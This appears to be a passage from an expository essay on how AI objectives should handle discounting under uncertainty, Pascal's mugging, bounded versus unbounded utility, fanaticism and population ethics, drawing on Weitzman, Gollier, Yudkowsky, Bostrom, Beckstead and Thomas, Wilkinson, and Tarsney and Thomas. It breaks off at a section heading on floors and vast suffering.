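Designers who are unsure which discount rate is right, or who represent people with different rates, may want to take an average. The result depends heavily on whether they average the rates or the weights those rates produce. With an equal mix of 1 per cent and 5 per cent, the average rate is 3 per cent, which gives a life a century from now a weight of 0.05. The weights under the two rates are 0.37 and 0.008, and their average is 0.19, the same weight that a single rate of 1.7 per cent would give.

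| Years from now | Single rate that gives the same weight | Share of the average that comes from the 1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8% | 60% |
| 50 | 2.1% | 87% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 98% |
| 500 | 1.1% | nearly 100% |

The weight under the higher rate shrinks so fast that the lower rate soon determines almost the whole average. After 500 years, the average weight is about 9,000 times the weight under a constant 3 per cent rate.

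Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, proved this for any finite set of possible long-run interest rates. Weitzman was writing about the return on capital, which nobody can predict for distant centuries because it depends on technology, growth and much else. An investor who must decide before learning the rate should average the discount weights, and the effective rate then falls over time towards the lowest possible one. Cropper, Freeman and colleagues (2014), in *Declining Discount Rates*, report that Britain and France have adopted declining rates, and trace the theory behind them to Weitzman.

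Christian Gollier showed that an equally plausible argument leads to the opposite conclusion. His argument converts today's cost into future money, whereas Weitzman's converts the future benefit into today's money. A dollar invested for a century grows to $2.70 at 1 per cent and to $131.50 at 5 per cent, or $67 on average. A project should therefore apparently return at least $67 per dollar, which implies a rate of 4.3 per cent, and over longer periods the rate rises towards 5 per cent. By Weitzman's method, a return of $5.30 is enough, so a project that returned $20 would be acceptable by his method but not by Gollier's.

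*How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (Gollier and Weitzman, 2009) resolved the two economists' dispute. Both simple averages ignore that an extra dollar does less for richer people, and people will be much richer if capital earns 5 per cent for a century. If wellbeing rises by the same amount each time consumption doubles, the 5 per cent case should get only about 2 per cent of the weight in Gollier's average. The required return then falls from $67 to $5.30, exactly Weitzman's figure. Other assumptions about wellbeing change the number, but the two methods still agree and the discount rate still falls towards the lowest possible rate.

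The result depends on the uncertainty lasting. Gollier and Weitzman assume that the rate, once revealed, never changes. If high and low rates alternated every few years, every long period would contain a similar mix of both, and the effective rate would hardly fall. The working paper *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) used two centuries of American interest rates to estimate the size of the effect. It found that a model in which changes in the rate are permanent fit the data about as well as one in which the rate drifts back to an average.

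If an AI designer averages the ethical views of people who disagree about discount rates, the resulting plan may change even when no one learns anything new. Weitzman's investor may also change plans, but does so in response to learning the true rate. Suppose half a group discounts at 1 per cent and half at 5 per cent, and a project would reduce wellbeing by 100 units in year 100 and raise it by 102 a year later. Averaging today, the group values the return at 100.9 units of year-100 wellbeing and approves the project. If it averages again in year 100, giving both halves equal weight, it values the return at 99.1 and cancels the project. To keep to its original decision, it would have to use the shifting weights of Pitis and of Millner and Heal, which by then give the 5 per cent half only 2 per cent of the total weight.

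Averaging over ethical views can also give a very unlikely view enormous influence. Suppose a designer is 99 per cent sure that wellbeing loses 2 per cent of its weight a year, and gives a 1 per cent chance to no discounting at all. The designer would then assign a life a thousand years from now a weight of about 0.01, which is four million times the weight it would have if the designer were certain of the 2 per cent rate. This assumes that both views give a life today a weight of 1. The designer could not instead scale the views so that each one's weights over all time added up to the same finite total, because in an endless future the undiscounted view's equal yearly weights would add up to infinity, however small they were.

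## Why designers put a limit on utility

An unlikely claim about the world can dominate an expected utility, much as an unlikely ethical view can dominate an average of discount weights. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many 3s, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but an agent that multiplies the number of lives by the probability that the threat is real should pay unless it thinks that probability is smaller than about 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3.

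In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) tells the story with smaller numbers. The victim is Blaise Pascal, the mathematician who argued that even a small chance of heaven outweighs any worldly gain. This fictional Pascal values every happy day equally and does not discount. The 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him. An unarmed mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days for the wallet, and Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is 100 happy days and the loss is one, so he hands over the wallet.

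### How payoffs outrun probabilities

Being more skeptical of larger promises helps Pascal only if their probability falls as fast as their size grows. It does not under Solomonoff induction, one standard way of assigning probabilities. This method treats each hypothesis as a computer program and halves its probability for every extra bit in the program, so a 20-bit hypothesis starts with a probability of about one in a million.

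In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky works out which promises this penalty can handle. A full description of a being that runs our world as a simulation would probably take more than 332 bits, so its probability would be below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A promise to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives would then have an expected value of less than one life. A googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros, and a hypothesis would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits to be improbable enough to offset a number that large. Yet a short program can compute a googolplex, so a promise to save that many lives is hardly less likely to be true than a promise to save 10¹⁰⁰. Yudkowsky therefore considers Bostrom's numbers too small to show the difficulty, since we can assign the mugger's claim a probability below 1 in 10¹⁸.

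An AI that worked this way could face the same problem without a mugger, because it would consider such scenarios itself. In some of them paying would save the people, and in others it would kill them. The problem would disappear if these possibilities cancelled exactly, but any slight imbalance, multiplied by numbers this large, would outweigh everything else in the calculation.

An expected-utility calculation may have no finite answer. The St Petersburg gamble, for example, offers a ½ chance of 2 units of utility, a ¼ chance of 4, an ⅛ chance of 8 and so on. Each possible outcome adds 1 to the expected utility, so the sum is infinite.

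*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves a more general result. It considers an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its evidence, where these probabilities stay above some positive computable function of the hypothesis's place in a list of programs. If the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, the largest payoff among the first n programs grows faster than any computable function of n. Infinitely many hypotheses then have payoffs larger in size than 1 divided by their probability. Each of these adds or subtracts at least 1 in the expected utility sum, so the sum does not converge. Under these conditions, a computable utility function gives finite expected utilities only if it is bounded.

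*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly. If the agent's utility is computable and has neither an upper nor a lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, so the agent has no basis for deciding whether to pay the mugger. The proof assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, an assumption de Blanc calls philosophically questionable. A designer could drop that assumption, use an uncomputable utility function or exclude some hypotheses, but de Blanc suggests that bounding utility may be the simplest approach.

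Bounded utility has a similar role in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026). Even if the fitness of the programs in its model settles at one level, a small chance of a single catastrophic program can send expected utility to minus infinity. But if average utility is a bounded and continuous function of fitness, expected utility also settles.

### What a bound stops

Let M be the most utility that a mugger could add, c the utility cost of paying, and p the probability that the mugger delivers. The expected gain from paying is at most pM, so the agent refuses whenever p is below c/M. If Pascal's utility could rise by at most the value of a million happy days, and paying cost him the value of one, he would refuse any promise with a probability below one in a million. The mugger's actual offer would have an expected value of less than a ten-billionth of a happy day.

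If the bound M were 10¹⁷ days, the same offer could be worth up to ten days, and Pascal might still hand over his wallet. Even with M at a million days, a mugger whom Pascal believed with a probability of 1 in 1,000 could win the wallet with a large enough promise. A bound therefore protects the agent only when the probability is below a threshold, which is the agent's loss from granting the request divided by the bound. Smaller requests lower this threshold. If the favour took only a thousandth of a day from Pascal and M were still a million days, he would have to consider chances as small as one in a billion.

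Yudkowsky's mugger makes a threat, so the agent's utility also needs a lower limit. An agent that discounts bounded rewards at a constant rate already has both limits.

*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* reports an older argument for bounded utility by Robert Aumann. If utility had no upper limit, then for any chance of winning, however small, some prize would be so good that people should give up a long and happy life for that chance.

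### The devil's 50,000 trades

A bound has its own drawbacks, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show with another story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

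Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value gambles must have at least one of three unattractive properties:

- A timid theory sometimes refuses any increase in a payoff, however large, to avoid a tiny reduction in its probability.
- A reckless theory would give up any sure payoff for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large one.
- An intransitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

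If the theory is not timid, a large enough increase in a payoff always makes up for a small enough cut in its probability. We can therefore start with any sure payoff and build a chain of gambles, each better than the one before, by repeatedly raising the payoff and cutting its probability. With cuts of 0.1 per cent, the probability falls to 1 in 10²¹ after about 48,000 steps, and more steps bring it as low as we like. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure payoff, so the theory is reckless.

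An objective that gives every gamble a single number cannot be intransitive, so its designer has to choose between timidity and recklessness. Bounded expected utility is timid. For example, the utility of x happy years could be 1,000x/(1,000 + x), which approaches 1,000 as x grows.

| Trades made | Happy years | Probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 498.5 |
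| 6 | 1 million | 0.994 | 993.0 |
| 7 | 10 million | 0.993 | 992.9 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | below 10⁻²¹ | below 10⁻¹⁸ |

The agent makes six trades and refuses the seventh. Ten times as many years would raise the utility of success by only 0.09 per cent, which doesn't make up for losing 0.1 per cent of the probability.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity is harder to defend in other cases. Suppose a machine has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid theory might imply that no number of lives would justify lowering that chance to 9.9 per cent. Now suppose the machine is changed so that it saves 10,000 lives, except in one success out of 100, when it saves 999. This looks like a clear improvement. Each further change multiplies the number of lives saved in the usual case by ten and reduces the number in the exceptional case by one. After 1,000 changes in total, the machine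 has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, this machine is better than the original, and the timid theory is wrong.

A bounded agent can also favor policies that help only in unlikely cases. In another of their examples, a utopia's historians cannot quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was secretly horrific. If the past was good, the world's value is already near the limit, so helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. The agent may therefore prefer a policy that helps a few people if the conspiracy theory is true to one that helps everyone if it is false.

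A reckless agent can value a version of the St Petersburg gamble above every possible result of that gamble, so whatever it won, it would rather trade its winnings for another play. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, under weak assumptions, it would prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite payoff. A civilisation with such preferences might keep spending nearly everything on a search for infinite value, though almost certain that none exists, when it could build a utopia instead.

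A designer who combines several ethical theories into one objective can accidentally make the agent reckless. Where Harsanyi's theorem applies, the objective must be a weighted sum of the theories' utilities, so one theory with unbounded utility and any positive weight makes the sum unbounded. The designer could cap the sum, but the agent might then reject an option that is better according to every theory.

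### Ignoring tiny probabilities

A designer could leave utility unbounded and have the agent ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. This proposal goes back to Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1714. Its main attraction is that the millionth life saved can still count as much as the first, whereas a bound reduces the value of additional lives.

The philosopher Bradley Monton defends the idea by arguing that people live only once. Maximising expected value works well over a long enough series of gambles, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a one-in-a-quadrillion gamble. This argument is weaker for an agent that makes many decisions. If it ignores a one-in-a-million risk of disaster in each of a million independent decisions, it ignores a 63 per cent chance that at least one disaster will happen.

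The simple rule also depends on how finely the agent divides up outcomes. A 50 per cent chance of ten happy years can be split into many specific possibilities, each of which may fall below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas therefore formulate a better version, tail discounting, in which the agent ignores the best and worst outcomes, up to a fixed probability at each end, except to break ties.

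Ignoring probabilities below a threshold stops Bostrom's mugger and handles ordinary gambles well, but it gives strange results near the threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one. The agent would still give up any sure payoff for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough one. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a principled threshold but admits that some arbitrariness remains.

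According to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen argues that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine the case for giving priority to the far future.

### A penalty on claims of vast influence

Another proposal changes the agent's probabilities. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that an agent should doubt any claim that it can decide the fate of a huge number of people. If X people exist, only a handful of them can each decide what happens to all X, so the agent should start with a probability of roughly 1/X that it is one of them. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty.

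The number of lives then cancels out of the calculation. Suppose the mugger produces evidence that is a million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The agent should then act as if roughly a million lives were at stake, whether the mugger mentions a billion people or a googolplex. Combined with a complexity penalty, this approach can also make expected utility finite. De Blanc's theorem no longer applies, because the probabilities fall as the payoffs rise and need not stay above any computable function.

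In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky describes an agent with a penalty that gives a very low starting probability to any claim that it can affect a huge number of people. A mugger tears open the sky to show his powers, but the agent still refuses to believe that he can save a googolplex people, because no one could ever observe enough evidence to overcome the penalty. Later a physicist finds simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy, and the agent rejects them because they would allow our descendants to number a googolplex. The penalty thus gives the agent false beliefs about physics, whereas a bound on utility would not change its beliefs.

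The leverage penalty is less of an obstacle when the future is of more ordinary size, and an agent that applies it could still come to believe that its choices affect a vast number of future people. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that the 100 billion or so humans who have ever lived will determine what becomes of it. The penalty gives this scenario a starting probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸. About 226 bits of evidence would overcome so low a probability, and our eyes send the brain around a million bits a second.

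Yudkowsky saw no better candidate than combining a leverage penalty with a complexity penalty, though he found the approach unsatisfactory. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* calls extreme scepticism towards muggers the most promising response to Beckstead and Thomas, though it accepts that an agent might still take some long shots.

### Accepting the gamble

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that we should accept such gambles. "Fanaticism" is Wilkinson's name for nearly the view that Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. In his main example, a donor can either spend $2,000 on bed nets that will certainly save one life or fund research with a tiny chance of enabling infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Wilkinson thinks the research is the better option, however small the chance.

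He gives little weight to the intuition that this is absurd, because people judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment, participants would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million.

His main arguments are about what happens to agents that refuse. One is that multiplying all the payoffs by the same number should not change which option is better. An agent that applies the utility curve from the devil's trades to lives saved prefers a 90 per cent chance of saving two people to saving one for certain. But it prefers saving 10,000 people for certain to a 90 per cent chance of saving 20,000.

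Another argument is that events nobody can change should not affect the choice. Suppose the same curve applies to the number of happy lives in all of history. If nobody else had ever lived, the agent would save one person for certain rather than take a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving 2,000. But if 10,000 people had lived happily in ancient Egypt, it would take the gamble. The agent would therefore need to know how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt before deciding whom to help. Some curves avoid the dependence in this example, but no curve bounded both above and below avoids it in every case.

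Tail discounting passes both tests, so Wilkinson gives a further argument against agents that use it. Suppose an agent is uncertain how much value there was in the ancient Indus Valley civilisation. If that uncertainty is large enough and has the right form, the risky option is at least as likely as the safe one to reach any given total value for the whole of history, and more likely to reach some totals. The agent should then take the risky option. Yet it knows that if it studied the Indus Valley and learned the true value, it would refuse that option, whatever the value was.

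This argument works only if there is a lot of uncertainty. If the safe option saves one life and the gamble has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, a spread of about a billion lives is enough in the family of distributions Wilkinson uses. He concedes that we may know too much about ancient history for the example to work as described. But the value of life elsewhere in the universe may be uncertain enough. In a later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends this kind of argument against objections from Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Zachary Goodsell.

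An agent that accepts fanaticism could still be open to constant demands. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The argument relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and a tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it, rather than on magic powers. A low enough bound on utility would justify refusing, but it would also limit how much a very large future population could count.

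Christian Tarsney proposes a middle position called permissivism, according to a summary of *Against Anti-Fanaticism*. On this view, an agent's preferences can be incomplete, so that they are neither fanatical nor opposed to fanaticism. An AI system with such preferences would still need another rule for choosing between options its preferences don't rank.

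## What a bounded objective implies about the number of people

How much a bound on utility limits the value of extra people depends on what the designer caps. The designer could cap each person's utility, cap the reward for each time step, apply a capped function to total wellbeing, or multiply average wellbeing by a capped function of the number of people.

### Four places to put the cap

The table compares these designs on populations whose members each live for one step, with no discounting. T is total wellbeing, N is the number of people, Q is their average wellbeing and w is one person's wellbeing. The curves are illustrative.

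| What the designer caps | Formula | 100 people at 10 | 10,000 people at 1, all at once | 10,000 people at 1, 100 at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's utility | Sum of w/(w + 10) over people | 50 | 909 | 909 |
| Each step's reward | Sum of T/(T + 1,000) over steps | 0.5 | 0.91 | 9.1 |
| A function of the total | T/(T + 1,000) | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| The value of numbers | Q × N/(N + 100) | 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

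Only the last formula ranks the smaller, happier population first.

A cap on each person's utility leaves the sum over people unbounded. The cap would stop Bostrom's mugger, who offers extra happy days to a single victim, but not Yudkowsky's, who can always threaten more people. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a blog post in defence of bounded utility, quotes a reader who raises the opposite problem. If only the value of extra people diminishes, a mugger can promise to create one copy of Alice and give her enormous utility. The last formula in the table has this problem because Q can grow without limit, so its designer would also have to cap individual wellbeing.

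A capped function of total wellbeing ranks outcomes that are certain in the same order as the total view does, because a larger total always scores higher. It therefore still implies the repugnant conclusion, and it differs from the total view only when the agent chooses between gambles.

When outcomes are uncertain, an agent that maximizes a bounded function of total wellbeing can overrule everyone affected. Suppose 100 people can either all have a wellbeing of 10 for certain, or face a coin toss that gives all of them either 25 or nothing. The toss offers each person 12.5 on average. But if the agent's utility is T/(T + 1,000), where T is total wellbeing, the certain option has an expected utility of 0.5 and the toss about 0.36, so the agent refuses the toss. A comment on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* mentions this kind of conflict, which philosophers call a violation of ex ante Pareto.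 Capping each person's utility before summing avoids the conflict, provided that each person's capped utility also describes which risks are worth taking for that person.

### A trillion lives for certain

Suppose all future lives are equally good, and an agent values a future with n of them at

V(n) = 1 − exp(−n/k)

with k set at 100 billion lives. The agent can have a trillion future lives for certain, or a 99.99 per cent chance of 100 billion billion (10²⁰) with extinction otherwise. The certain trillion is worth 1 − e⁻¹⁰, or 0.99995. The gamble is worth 0.9999, so the agent turns it down, although it offers almost 100 million times as many lives on average. The total view would accept the gamble at any probability of success above one in 100 million. Beckstead and Thomas would call the bounded agent timid.

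The same agent would accept a much higher risk of extinction when the safe option contains few lives. The table shows the highest risk it would accept for a chance at an unlimited number of future lives, alongside the highest risk that an agent using the curve n/(n + k) with the same k would accept.

| Future lives guaranteed | Risk accepted with 1 − exp(−n/k) | Risk accepted with n/(n + k) |
|---|---|---|
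| 10 billion | 90% | 91% |
| 100 billion | 37% | 50% |
| 1 trillion | 0.0045% | 9% |
| 10 trillion | practically none | 1% |

Both curves are bounded, with the same limit and the same slope at zero, yet the agent with n/(n + k) would accept the gamble that the other refuses. We can therefore infer little about the risks an agent would take with humanity's future from the fact that its objective is bounded.

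The choice of k matters even more because estimates of the future population vary widely. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) lists scenarios from 10¹⁴ future lives, if people stay on Earth and last about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds fill the Milky Way.

| Scenario | Future lives | Value at k = 10¹¹ | Value at k = 10¹⁸ | Value at k = 10³⁰ |
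|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 1 | 0.0001 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Earth with digital life | 10¹⁸ | 1 | 0.63 | 10⁻¹² |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Solar System with digital life | 10³⁰ | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At k = 10¹¹ the agent is nearly indifferent between these futures, so it cares almost only about whether people survive for the next few thousand years. If k is 10³⁰, it would give up a guaranteed future on Earth for a tiny chance of settling the galaxy, much as an agent following the total view would.

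Greaves and MacAskill argue that risk aversion strengthens the case for prioritizing the far future, because the best far-future projects reduce the risk of catastrophe. On the standard account, a risk-averse agent's utility is a concave function of total welfare, so each extra unit of welfare adds less utility than the one before. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $100 spent on bed nets saves 0.025 lives, and that $1 billion spent on reducing existential risk lowers it by at least 0.001 percentage points. On their main estimate of the future population, $100 spent on reducing existential risk does as much good as saving a trillion lives.

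With the exponential curve and k at 100 billion, the whole future is worth at most what 100 billion lives would be worth if each counted as much as the first. If the catastrophe is extinction, $100 spent on reducing the risk is then worth only about 0.1 lives. Bed nets lose value too, because if humanity survives and becomes numerous, the total ends up so near the limit that a life saved today adds almost nothing. The nets therefore matter only if extinction comes early, and if the chance of that is 10 per cent, $100 spent on them is worth roughly 0.0023 lives. Reducing the risk still does more good, as Greaves and MacAskill expected, but its advantage falls from about 40 trillion to one to about 40 to one.

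### A cap on each step's reward

Suppose everyone is equally well off and each year's reward is N/(N + 10 billion), where N is the number of people alive. Today's population of eight billion gives a reward of 0.44 a year, and no population can give more than 1. With a discount rate of 2 per cent, keeping today's population forever is worth about 22.7, while an unlimited population from today onwards would be worth 51. So no possible future is worth more than 2.25 times as much as keeping today's population forever.

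Growth takes time, which lowers the stakes further. If a plan keeps the population at eight billion for 200 years and then raises it to any size, however large, the growth adds only 0.54. The agent would reject the plan if it carried more than about a 2.3 per cent risk of immediate extinction.

Without discounting, a longer history can always be worth more, but people still count for less if they live in crowded times. An additional person in a year with 90 billion people adds one twenty-fifth as much value as one in a year with 10 billion. If the population grows over time, later people get less weight, even though the formula contains no date. An agent with this objective would prefer ten billion people alive in each of a thousand years to ten trillion alive in a single year.

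### Diminishing numbers and the hermit

The variable-value view multiplies average wellbeing by a capped function of the number of people. Hurka (1983) proposed it in *Value and population size* to capture the common opinion that population growth is more valuable when there are few people than when there are many. An analogy with endangered species supports this opinion, since people go to great lengths to save the last few members of a species but do much less to save one member of a common species. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng discussed a version in 1989 under the name Theory X′, after "Theory X", Derek Parfit's name for the unknown correct theory of population.

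In *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?* (1991), Sider presents an objection that James Hudson had adapted from Parfit. The objection is about creating a hermit who has a life worth living and never affects anyone else. Whether this makes the world better should not depend on how the ancient Egyptians lived, but Hurka's view implies that it does.

With the formula Q × N/(N + 100) from the first table, the value of a world equals T/(N + 100), and a new person improves the world only if their wellbeing is above that value. A world of 100 people with a wellbeing of 10 has a value of 5, so adding a hermit with a wellbeing of 1 lowers it to 4.98. If 10,000 Egyptians had also once lived at a wellbeing of 0.1, the world's value before adding the hermit would be only about 0.2, and adding the hermit would make the world slightly better.

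Sider shows that a theory can avoid this problem and still give diminishing value to additional people. His "geometrism" ranks the good lives from best to worst, counts the first life's wellbeing in full, divides the second's by a number r slightly above 1, the third's by r², and so on. It does the same for bad lives, starting with the worst, and adds the two sums. Adding a life worth living always makes the world better, but if r is 1.01, no population in which everyone has a wellbeing of 10 can be worth more than 1,010.

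Sider does not endorse geometrism, because it has extreme implications for distribution. Among 100 people with good lives, the worst off gets 37 per cent of the weight of the best off, so the agent would take one unit of wellbeing from the worst off to give the best off 0.4. The person ranked 1,000th gets about one twenty-thousandth of the full weight.

The Egyptians' lives also affect how much each hermit counts if someone creates two, one happy and one miserable. If thousands of Egyptians were happier than the happy hermit and none was miserable, the happy hermit counts for almost nothing and the miserable one counts in full. If thousands were more miserable than the miserable hermit and none was happy, the miserable hermit counts for almost nothing and the happy one counts in full.

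### People whom a choice cannot affect

The Egyptians are an example of a background population, the people and animals who will have existed whatever the agent does. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas prove that when the background is large enough, variable-value views agree with a critical-level view whose critical level is the average wellbeing of the background.

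The formula T/(N + 100) shows why. Let the background population contain B individuals with average wellbeing c. A newcomer improves the world if their wellbeing exceeds cB/(B + 100), which is almost exactly c when B is large. If n newcomers with wellbeing w arrive, and n is small compared with B, the world's value changes by about n(w − c)/B, so doubling the number of newcomers roughly doubles the change, as it would on an additive view.

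This brings back the conclusions that variable-value views were meant to avoid. If the background average is zero, adding enough lives barely worth living is better than adding any given number of excellent lives. If the average is above zero, adding many lives worth living but below that average can be worse than adding miserable lives.

The background is probably very large. About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, and Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs. They start from a low estimate of 10¹¹ wild mammals alive at any time and assume that a tenth die each year. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. Weighting mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, so that a mouse counts for less than a person, still leaves about 10¹³.

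Tarsney and Thomas consider average utilitarianism, which gives no value to the number of people as such. They assume that 10¹⁰ people exist now with an average wellbeing of 1, and that 10¹⁷ future people will exist with an average of 2 if humanity avoids a catastrophe, which has a probability of one half. The background population has an average wellbeing of zero. To reduce the risk by one in 100 million, the present generation should give up 0.000002 per cent of its wellbeing if there is no background population, 0.004 per cent if that population is 10¹³, and 20 per cent if it is 10²⁰. The corresponding critical-level view would also require 20 per cent.

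The result doesn't always favour a large future population. If the background consists mostly of alien civilisations whose members live better than our descendants will, then c is high and every additional human life counts as a loss. Nobody knows whether such civilisations exist, so a designer who uses a variable-value view makes the value of human survival depend on a guess about them.

A designer could avoid the problem by counting only people the agent can still affect. A reinforcement-learning agent does nearly this by default, because its return includes only rewards from now on. Leaving out the past changes no decision when the objective is a plain sum, but it can make the agent time-inconsistent when the objective is a bounded function of that sum.

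Suppose an agent counts only future lives and values n of them at n/(n + k), with k at 100 billion. After the next 100 billion lives, it will choose between another 100 billion for certain and a 45 per cent chance of a trillion more. Today it plans to gamble, because the gamble scores 0.69 and the safe option 0.67. Once the first 100 billion people have lived, the agent no longer counts them. The safe option then scores 0.5 and the gamble 0.41, so it abandons the plan. Tarsney and Thomas describe a similar conflict between two average utilitarians who each count only the future. The first creates a person with a wellbeing of −1 instead of one with a wellbeing of 0, solely to change what the second will choose.

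### Does a vast universe make every bound irrelevant?

Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay for Forethought applies a similar argument to any bound on the value of the whole universe. The universe is probably so large that humanity can change its total value only slightly, and a small enough piece of any smooth curve is almost straight. They conclude that such a bound makes no practical difference, and that an agent with this kind of bound would act as if value were linear in resources.

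This is right for the curve n/(n + k). If there are already B equally good lives elsewhere, adding n more raises the value by

[k/(B + k)] × [n/(n + B + k)]

The first factor is the same for every option, so it cannot affect the choice. The second factor is the original curve with B + k in place of k. If there are 10²² lives elsewhere, the agent's effective k is also about 10²². It would then give up a guaranteed trillion lives for a chance of 100 billion billion if that chance were above roughly one in 100 million, as the total view would.

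For the exponential curve the claim is wrong. There, adding n lives to B existing ones raises the value by

exp(−B/k) × [1 − exp(−n/k)]

The background only multiplies every option by the same number, so the agent still prefers the certain trillion to the 99.99 per cent gamble, even if there are 10²² lives elsewhere. The curve is nearly straight only over changes much smaller than k, however small those changes are compared with the universe. (A programmer would have to subtract the background first. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 1 − exp(−B/k) rounds to exactly 1 once B passes about 3.7 trillion, and then every option looks the same.)

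If an agent with the exponential curve is unsure how many others exist, it acts almost entirely as if humanity is alone, even if it considers this very unlikely, because its actions matter enormously more if few others exist. The conspiracy theory about a utopia's past could dominate a bounded agent's choices for the same reason.

### Capping goods and bads separately or together

A designer could instead cap the value an AI assigns to the difference humanity makes, ignoring the rest of the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such an AI may choose a worse prospect for the universe as a whole. Suppose the rest of the universe contains either no good lives or 10 billion, with equal probability. Plan A adds 10 billion in either case. Plan B adds 21 billion if there are none and nothing otherwise. Plan B is better for the universe, because it gives equal chances of 10 or 21 billion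 good lives in total, while Plan A gives equal chances of 10 or 20 billion. But if the AI values an addition of d billion at d/(d + 10), the expected value is 0.5 for A and about 0.34 for B, so it chooses A.

A designer who accepts this must still decide how to combine good things, such as flourishing lives, with bad things, such as lives of suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two methods. If g is the amount of good, b the amount of bad and v the capped curve, separate aggregation gives v(g) + v(−b), while joint aggregation gives v(g − b).

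Let one unit be a star system filled with the happy and free society that Moorhouse and MacAskill call a common-sense utopia. Let v(x) = x/(x + 1) for positive amounts, and let v(−x) = −v(x). One such utopia then has a value of 1/2, halfway from zero to the upper limit of 1.

| Units of good | Units of bad | Capped separately | Capped together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10²² | 0 | 1 | 1 |
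| 10²² | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10²² | 10 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 10²² + 1 | 10²² | 0 | 0.5 |

Humanity could reach about 10²² stars. On the separate method, a civilisation that fills them all loses half its value if one part in 10²² goes to bad things. The same share of the world's present wealth, which is about $400 trillion, would be four millionths of a cent. The loss is so large because the value of the good is too close to its cap for more good to make up for the bad, which is still on the steep part of its own curve.

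A higher cap makes the agent somewhat more tolerant. If the halfway point were a million star systems instead of one, losing half the value would take one part in 10¹⁶. But a common-sense utopia around a single star would then be worth only a millionth of the maximum, and the low cap was supposed to make such a society count as a great success.

The result also depends on what the designer counts as a separate bad. Suppose every life in the galaxy-spanning civilisation is happy overall but includes some pain, and the pain comes to 1 per cent of everything that happens. The future scores 1 if the designer adds up whole lives, because none of them is bad overall, but almost zero if the designer adds up moments, because there are then 10²⁰ units of bad.

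Under joint aggregation, a future can contain a great deal of suffering and still count as good, as long as the good outweighs it. Moorhouse and MacAskill object to what they call scale tipping, shown in the last row of the table. If vast amounts of good and bad cancel exactly, the future is worth no more than extinction, but adding one happy star system lifts it halfway to the best possible score. A variable-value view avoids this, because one star system hardly changes the average across so many. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a wide range of futures would count as nearly the best on only one kind of bounded view, joint aggregation with a low cap on humanity's contribution, and they find that view implausible.

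### What a floor does to vast suffering

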